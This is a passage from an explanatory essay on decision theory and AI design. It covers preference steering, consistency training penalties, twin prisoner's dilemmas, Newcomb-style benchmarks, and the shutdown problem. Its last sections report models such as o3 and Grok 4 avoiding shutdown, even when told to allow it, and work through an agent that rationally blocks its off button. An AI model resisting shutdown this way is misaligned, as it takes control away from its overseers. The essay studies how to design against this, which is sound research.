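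The other reply is that effort is the wrong measure. A translator may care which charity receives a donation and still translate equally well for both. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Katarina Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences predicted which donations they recommended and what they refused to do, but had mixed effects or none on how well they performed tasks. This matters for a purchasing program, whose task is to choose. A program that ranked one country's suppliers above another's might write equally good reports for both and still give most of its orders to the first. Zhou and Ackerman are therefore right that a troubling preference expressed on a questionnaire need not motivate a model, but their experiment gives little reassurance about tasks that consist of making choices. They also did not test the most advanced models.

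On the interpretive reading, the result makes it harder to say that the models want the outcomes they rank highly. We usually ascribe a desire to someone because it makes sense of many things they do, but in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment it makes sense only of the models' answers. The result doesn't affect the normative reading, because consistent answers satisfy the axioms even if the model has no inclination to act on them.

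### Changing values inside a model

To show that a model has internalised a utility function, researchers would have to find what represents the utility, change it, and observe the changes in behaviour that the theory predicts. Suppose an engineer finds a pattern of activation that seems to represent how much the purchasing program values reliability. Strengthening it should make the program order from reliable suppliers, pay more for a guarantee and spend longer checking delivery records. An equally large change in a random direction should not have these effects. Strengthening the pattern also should not change the program's estimate of how likely the port is to close, or stop it from doing arithmetic.

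*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) offers a way to test whether a model's beliefs are separate from its utilities. It infers both from the model's decisions, then changes the prompt to specify how bad different mistakes are. For example, if overlooking an illness is as bad as a false alarm, a doctor should treat any patient who is more likely than not to be ill. If overlooking it is ten times as bad, the doctor should treat any patient whose probability of illness is above 1/11. A model with separate beliefs and utilities should change its decisions by the predicted amount, while its probability estimates stay the same. The closer the actual change in decisions is to the predicted one, the stronger the evidence that beliefs and utilities are separate. The test changes only the prompt, so it would also work on closed models.

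Other researchers intervene on the activations, a method called steering. *BACH-V* (2026) starts from the idea that the same direction in a model's activations can be used both to detect a value and to change it. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) adds directions for moral principles to the model's activations, and also tests whether smaller sets of internal features are enough to change its behaviour. Such experiments address the weakness of Mazeika and colleagues' probes, which could show only that the information was present in the activations.

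One pitfall of steering is that a large change can affect more than its target. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) steered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct towards particular values, such as those measured by a standard psychological questionnaire. Stronger steering raised the model's questionnaire scores but lowered its score on a general knowledge test, so the researchers limited the strength to keep that loss below five points. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026), which steers a model between immediate and long-term rewards, reports that its strongest intervention was 36 to 63 per cent as large as the activations it altered. A change of that size may disrupt much more than the model's patience. The paper's weaker interventions, at less than 8 per cent, would be more convincing if they also changed the model's choices.

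*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) scores steering by how much it raises the probability of the long-term answer relative to the immediate one. This measure is sensitive, but it could also rise if steering only made the model more inclined to talk about the future. A model that had become more patient should also accept a lower rate of interest for waiting, and make different plans in tasks where nobody mentions patience.

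*The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closest to the test that the causal reading needs. It estimates an internal direction that represents a player's incentive in simple games, then pushes the model along it and measures how strongly the model prefers one move to the other. The effect was weak and appeared only in some games. In the two Qwen models it was strongest where the incentive alone determines the better move, as expected, and random directions of the same size had almost no effect. The result for Llama is harder to interpret because, in games where one move was better whatever the other player did, Llama already gave that move a probability of about 0.81, which left little room for improvement.

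This is modest evidence that some models use a representation of incentives when they choose. It does not show that they have internalised expected utility, because the experiment changes a quantity that enters the decision, not how the model combines quantities. Disabling one part of the machine with circuits stopped it from weighting outcomes by their probabilities. To run an equivalent experiment on a language model, researchers would have to find whatever multiplies probabilities by utilities, disable it, and show that the model still represented the probabilities but no longer used them to choose.

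## Designing AI agents to satisfy a decision model

Researchers have found only modest evidence that language models contain a principle of rational choice, but a designer can try to build one in. If the designer succeeds, the principle describes how the agent does choose as well as how it should.

*Normative and Descriptive Rationality* (2018) argues that rationality plays a primarily normative role in AI. When researchers call a machine rational, they are comparing it with a benchmark, not merely describing how it acts. Many use expected utility as the benchmark, which the paper considers too narrow because people also act without clear goals and reflect on which goals to have. It argues that the standard for how machines ought to reason actually comes from a description of how people reason, because human reasoning is the only commonly accepted example of rationality, people work more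 easily with machines that reason as they do, and they fear machines they can't predict.

The first claim is plausible, since designers choose what they want a machine to do. The second fits a program that has to explain its orders to a human buyer, but it doesn't fit bounded optimality, which concerns only how well a program performs on its machine. The paper allows for such exceptions. A designer who copied people would also have to decide whether to copy the usual answers to the Allais problem, which a description of people can't settle.

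Choosing a benchmark isn't enough to predict how the agent will behave. Suppose a company trains a purchasing program by rewarding the orders with the highest expected utility. If the port is equally reliable throughout training, a program that learns only to order from Supplier A will receive the full reward, so the company has to test it under other conditions or examine its internal workings. The company also has to check the program's goals. If the reward counted punctual deliveries but ignored prices, the program might maximise expected utility perfectly with the wrong utilities.

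Nobody can test every condition, so the prediction depends on how the agent generalises from its training. A pessimistic model of this, published by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar in 2023, assumes that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that would have produced the best behaviour in training. In an unfamiliar situation where the agent can shut down or do several other things, most of these functions would lead it to choose something other than shutting down, provided it cares enough about later rewards.

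In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) rejects the assumption that these functions are equally likely. Someone who has learned not to steal garden snakes will not steal an albino snake either, even if they have never seen one. Trained models also respond to general features, such as whether an act is theft. He is right that agents carry over more from training than the model allows. But the company still has to find out whether its program has carried over the formula for expected utility or something else, such as a habit of ordering from A.

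### Training towards the axioms

Developers usually need correct answers or human ratings to train a model. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes a training signal that requires neither. It relies on representation theorems, which guarantee that if a set of choices satisfies the theorem's axioms, some objective fits those choices. Savage's theorem covers preferences among every conceivable act, so Andrews uses related theorems that apply to a finite list of answers. If a model's answers pass the test given by one of these theorems, no further test of the same answers can show that the model violates that standard of rationality.

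A developer generates artificial choice problems, collects the model's answers, and calculates a penalty that measures how far the answers are from fitting any single objective. The developer can report the penalty as a score or add it to the training loss. Adding it to the loss trains the model to give mutually consistent answers, although nobody has specified which answers are correct.

Andrews describes three penalties. The first is for incoherent probabilities. Suppose the purchasing program puts the probability of an open port at 0.8 and the probability of a closed port at 0.3. As with the incoherent credences about a coin, a trader can sell it a ticket on each and make a certain profit, here 0.10, or 0.05 per ticket. The penalty is the largest certain loss that any combination of bets can produce:

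L(p) = max_b min_ω Σ b_i·(1_i(ω) − p_i), where Σ|b_i| ≤ 1

Here p_i is the program's probability for event *i*, and b_i is the trader's stake on it, which is negative if the trader bets against the event. The term 1_i(ω) is 1 if the event happens in state ω and 0 otherwise. The trader chooses the stakes, and their earnings are measured in the state where they earn the least. In the example, the trader does best by betting half a unit against each event, which earns 0.05 whether the port is open or closed.

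The second penalty is for inconsistent spending. On Monday steel costs 2 and copper costs 1, and the program spends 10 on four units of steel and two of copper. On Tuesday the prices swap, and it spends 10 on two units of steel and four of copper. On each day it could have bought the other day's goods for 8. If more is always better, Monday's choice implies that Monday's goods are better and Tuesday's choice implies the opposite, so no utility function fits both. The penalty is the fraction by which we would have to shrink the budgets to remove the contradiction, which is 0.2 here.

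The third penalty tests beliefs and utilities together. Suppose the program can buy tickets that pay $1 if the port is open and tickets that pay $1 if it is closed.

| Day | Price of an "open" ticket | Price of a "closed" ticket | "Open" tickets bought | "Closed" tickets bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $0.60 | $0.30 | 4 | 2 |
| Tuesday | $0.45 | $0.45 | 4 | 6 |

These purchases pass the spending test, because the program could not have afforded Tuesday's tickets on Monday. But on Monday it bought more "open" tickets than "closed" ones, although they cost twice as much. Unless it likes risk, this makes sense only if it thinks the port is at least twice as likely to be open as closed. On Tuesday, when both kinds cost the same, it bought more "closed" tickets, which makes sense only if it thinks the port is at least as likely to be closed as open. No single set of beliefs fits both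 days. To measure the contradiction, Andrews ignores differences between holdings, starting with the smallest, until the contradiction disappears. Here that happens once we stop counting six tickets as more than four, which means ignoring any difference in which the smaller holding is at least two thirds of the larger. The penalty is therefore one third.

Andrews runs no experiment. The studies he cites did not use his penalties for training, but they suggest that training can make models more consistent. Linlu Qiu and colleagues trained language models on the predictions of a Bayesian model, and the improvement carried over to new tasks. Another team rewarded a model only for forecasting real events correctly, and its forecasts also became more consistent with one another. The spending penalty may have less to correct, since Yiting Chen and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 scored above 0.997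 on average in each of four domains, on a scale where 1 is perfect consistency. However, they used only two goods and a limited number of budgets. Andrews found no study that had applied the third test to a language model.

Andrews stresses that a model could incur no penalties and still have terrible beliefs or goals. The first penalty would be zero if the purchasing program reported every day that the port was certain to be closed. A program that always ordered from whichever supplier offered its developer the largest bribe could pass every test. Developers therefore need to combine the penalties with other training.

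Designers also have to decide which axioms to enforce. The third penalty would discourage a preference for known over unknown chances, which some people consider sensible. Andrews notes that researchers have developed weaker tests that permit this preference. He also suggests describing each problem in several ways and counting any disagreement between the answers as a violation. This would address the effects of wording and order that critics found in language models' preferences. However, a model might still learn to be consistent in artificial problems and not in real orders.

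### The twin prisoner's dilemma

A designer who has settled on a norm may still have reason not to build an agent that follows it. A criterion defines which choices are right, while a procedure is how an agent chooses. Under causal decision theory's criterion, the right option is the one expected to cause the best results. Under evidential decision theory, the right option is the one you would be most pleased to learn you had chosen, because the theory counts what your choice indicates about the world as well as what it causes.

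The two theories disagree about the twin prisoner's dilemma, in which an agent plays against an exact copy of itself. The players choose separately and cannot communicate. The agent's payoff comes first.

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Let q be the probability that the copy cooperates. If the agent's choice cannot affect q, cooperating is worth 3q and defecting is worth

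5q + 1·(1 − q) = 1 + 4q

Defecting is better by 1 + q for any value of q, so causal decision theory recommends it. Under evidential decision theory, cooperating is worth 3 and defecting is worth 1, because an exact copy will make the same choice as the agent. If the copy is imperfect and makes the same choice with probability m, cooperating is worth 3m and defecting is worth 5 − 4m, so cooperating is still better when m is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent.

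Suppose a designer accepts the causal criterion and has not yet made the copies. Both players will run the program the designer writes, so the choice of program causes both moves. Two copies that cooperate earn 3 each, while two that defect earn 1 each. By the causal criterion, the designer should therefore install a program that cooperates, even though each copy will violate that criterion when it plays. Anyone who predicted the copies' moves from the designer's theory of rationality would get them wrong.

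The designer's reasoning has two limits. A program that cooperated with everybody would earn 0 against a stranger who defected, so the designer should install one that cooperates only when it has good evidence that it faces a copy. If a rival already runs a finished copy that the designer cannot change, the designer's choice affects only one player, so by the causal criterion the designer should install defection.

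In Shlegeris's *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, a question-and-answer thread on the Effective Altruism Forum with a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, participants argued about how much this distinction matters. One participant was sympathetic to causal decision theory but did not think anybody should build AI systems that always follow it. On this view, philosophers are asking what makes a decision rational, while AI researchers are asking which algorithm to install, and the two questions can have different answers.

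Another participant thought these were the same question, asked once about a brain and once about a computer, and that a theory must be flawed if it recommends abandoning itself. If a causal agent could rewrite itself today, it would choose to cooperate with copies made tomorrow but not with copies made yesterday, even if both were equally similar to it. It seems arbitrary for the date to matter, but someone who accepts the causal criterion can answer that the agent can still influence tomorrow's copies.

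Functional decision theory avoids the problem by judging whole patterns of behaviour. As *On Functional Decision Theory* explains, the theory's supporters judge a pattern's rationality by how good it is for the agent, so they recommend cooperating with a twin. But they must sometimes recommend an act that the agent knows will make things worse. In an example by the philosopher William MacAskill, you must take one of two boxes. The right box is empty and costs $100. A predictor who is almost never wrong has foreseen that you will take it, and has therefore put a bomb in the left box. You know all this, yet functional decision theory recommends the left box, because agents who would take it almost never find a bomb there. Many philosophers consider this absurd. However, a designer who is about to make two copies needn't resolve the dispute, since both theories recommend that the copies cooperate.

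### Testing models on Newcomb-like problems

The twin dilemma resembles a problem devised by the physicist William Newcomb. A predictor offers you a closed box and an open box containing $1,000. If it predicted that you would take only the closed box, it put $1 million inside, and otherwise it left the box empty. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, because your choice can't change what is already in the closed box. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the closed box, because people who do so usually find the million.

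In December 2024 Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions about such problems. According to Epoch AI, the current version, DTBench, has 537 multiple-choice questions, most of them written by Oesterheld. Of these, 407 test capability and have correct answers, and random guessing would score 40 per cent on them. Anthropic includes these 407 in an index of how well models reason about questions whose answers are hard to verify. The other 130 are about attitudes, such as whether to take one box, and have no agreed answers.

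*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) quotes an example of each kind. One capability question is whether Alice should wear a sleep mask before facing a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, which requires working out how seeing the contents would affect her choice. One attitude question is what to do in a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy. The study also uses the share of matching answers to measure how similar two models are, and reports that signals of similarity can lead models to cooperate. But matching answers are only indirect evidence of how likely two models are to make the same move in a prisoner's dilemma, so two models that agree on 80 per cent of the questions will not necessarily make the same move 80 per cent of the time.

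Oesterheld and colleagues found that models that scored better on the capability questions, and on general tests, were more likely to take one box. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* describes that result and adds an informal test of models from early 2026. More capable models may understand the problem better, or they may have learned more from writers who favour taking one box, so the correlation does not prove that this answer is right.

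The 2026 test also included the smoking lesion problem, in which smoking is harmless but a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke. Under causal decision theory, someone who enjoys smoking should smoke, but under the simplest version of evidential decision theory they should not, because smoking would be evidence of the lesion. The models took one box in Newcomb's problem and chose to smoke in this one. Functional decision theory implies both choices, but the models could equally have learned a popular answer to each problem without following any theory.

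Attitude questions can also measure something other than a decision theory. In one, an assistant notices that Alice's machine learning program will produce an agent that behaves more like a causal than an evidential decision theorist, and the question is whether the assistant must warn her. Claude Opus 4.7 said no all four times, which counts as the causal answer. As *Opus 4.7 Part 1* points out, the answer also depends on other things, such as when an assistant should volunteer information.

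*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* (2026) tested whether training can change these attitudes. The researchers trained Kimi K2.6 on twin dilemmas in which each player earned 1 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected, while a lone defector earned 2 and a lone cooperator lost 1. They sampled sixteen responses to each prompt, scored each response by its average result against the others, and reinforced those that scored above the group's average.

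Suppose twelve of the attempts cooperate and four defect. Against the other fifteen, a cooperator averages about 0.47 and a defector averages 1.6. The group's average is 0.75, so training reinforces defection. If this continues until every attempt defects, they all score 0, although they would all score 1 if they all cooperated. The training compares each attempt with the others as if their moves were fixed, as causal decision theory does.

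Training Kimi on one kind of game also changed what it said in abstract discussion. After 70 steps, it was 3.4 times as likely to say that causal decision theory was correct. On the attitude questions, 24 answers changed from evidential to causal, and only two changed the other way. Before the training, Kimi never agreed that cooperating with a twin was irrational, but afterwards it agreed 18 times out of 20.

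The researchers deliberately made the effect easy to produce, and they do not know how large it would be in ordinary training. Still, the experiment shows a risk for a designer who wants copies to cooperate, because rewarding each copy for its own success can teach them to defect. One solution might be to score each attempt as if the other player had made the same move, which would give cooperation 1 and defection 0.

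### Incomplete preferences and shutdown

Elliott Thornley, who argued that incomplete preferences need not expose an agent to sure losses, also thinks designers could use such preferences to make AI systems safer. He wants an agent that shuts down when somebody presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. An agent that maximises expected utility can easily fail the second requirement.

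Suppose the purchasing agent expects 82 if it keeps running and 0 if it shuts down. The probability that somebody presses the shutdown button is 0.5 if the agent leaves the button alone, 0.1 if it blocks the button and 0.9 if it encourages a press. Leaving the button alone is therefore worth 41, blocking it 73.8 and encouraging a press 8.2, so the agent blocks the button. Thornley proved more generally that, under six assumptions, an agent will try to prevent a press if it prefers the outcome it expects without one, and will try to cause a press if it prefers the outcome it expects after one.

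Thornley proposes an agent that has preferences only between histories of the same length. If a one-day run could earn 70 or 82, it prefers 82, and if a two-day run could earn 164 or 170, it prefers 170. But it has no preference between earning 82 in one day and either of the two-day results. This is a preferential gap rather than indifference, because a slightly better order would give an indifferent agent a reason to keep running. Preferential gaps violate completeness.

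An agent has little reason to resist shutdown if running longer does not compensate it for earning less. If blocking the shutdown button reduces its earnings by 1, then however long it runs, it will earn 1 less than it could have earned in a run of that length.

Thorstad describes experiments in which Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues (2026) trained agents to behave like this. The agents moved around a grid collecting coins, and could make a game longer by stepping on a button. The researchers used a reward that discounts repeated choices of the same length, so that agents would vary how long their games lasted. They measured neutrality by

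Neutrality = −Σ P(l)·log₂ P(l)

where P(l) is the probability that the agent chooses length *l*. With two lengths, neutrality is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time, and about 0.47 if it chooses one of them nine times out of ten. They measured usefulness by the share of the available coins that the agent collected at each length, averaged over the lengths it chose. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both measures.

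Thorstad objects that this measure of usefulness leaves out a large loss. Suppose an agent can collect at most one coin in a short game and two in a long one. A neutral agent that chooses each length half the time and always collects every available coin has a usefulness of 1, but it averages only 1.5 coins. An ordinary agent would extend every game and collect two. If the long game contained 100 coins, the neutral agent would average 50.5 and the ordinary agent would collect 100. Thorstad calls this loss a "safety tax". Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

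An agent designed not to care how long it runs is less useful in some ways, but the designer intends part of that loss, since an agent that will do anything to run longer might also disable its off switch. If a factory decides how long its purchasing agent runs, the agent can still place the best order each day without caring about the length of its run. The loss matters more for a machine that has to keep itself going, such as a robot that must recharge its own battery to finish a job.

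Thorstad also doubts that a designer needs to make an agent's preferences incomplete to get it to shut down. Thornley's theorem assumes that the agent cares only about what happens after it interferes with the shutdown button, not about the interference itself. An agent that cared about human wishes would distinguish ignoring a request to shut down from obeying it. The request is also evidence that continuing may be harmful. If the purchasing agent concludes from it that continuing carries a 2 per cent risk of a disaster worth −10,000, continuing is worth about −120, and the agent will prefer to shut down even if its preferences are complete.

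This works only if the agent trusts the person making the request and counts the disaster as bad. Thornley's design is meant to prevent resistance even if the agent's goals are wrong, so it is more attractive to a designer who is unsure whether training has given the agent the right ones. Thorstad replies that imperfect alignment is far from enough to make an agent cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning, and that nobody has adequately defended the assumption that imperfectly aligned agents would do so.

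The experiments he discusses do not settle how much protection designers need. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues told thirteen models that continuing with a list of mathematics problems would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4, avoided the shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. When told to allow the shutdown, o3 avoided it 2 per cent of the time and GPT-5 never did, but Grok 4 still did so 72 per cent of the time. A team at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three models by telling them exactly how to comply. Clearer instructions seem to help a lot, at least when nothing important depends on continuing.

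A designer might also reject continuity. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models each option as a pair, a decision about shutdown and an act. It requires the preference about shutdown and the preferences among acts to be independent of each other. Utilities are "non-Archimedean" if no amount of one good can make up for the loss of another. An agent with such utilities could rank obeying a shutdown instruction above any saving on factory parts. But it might then spend the whole budget making sure it never missed an instruction.

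Thornley's design gives up the completeness axiom, and a designer can have good reason to do this for a machine even if completeness is a sound requirement for people. Giving it up would complicate the use of Andrews's penalties. An agent that chooses between short and long runs at random will sometimes make choices that no single ranking fits, and training it to be consistent could remove the gap in its preferences that stops it from resisting shutdown. A developer using both methods would have to exclude choices about run length from the consistency tests.
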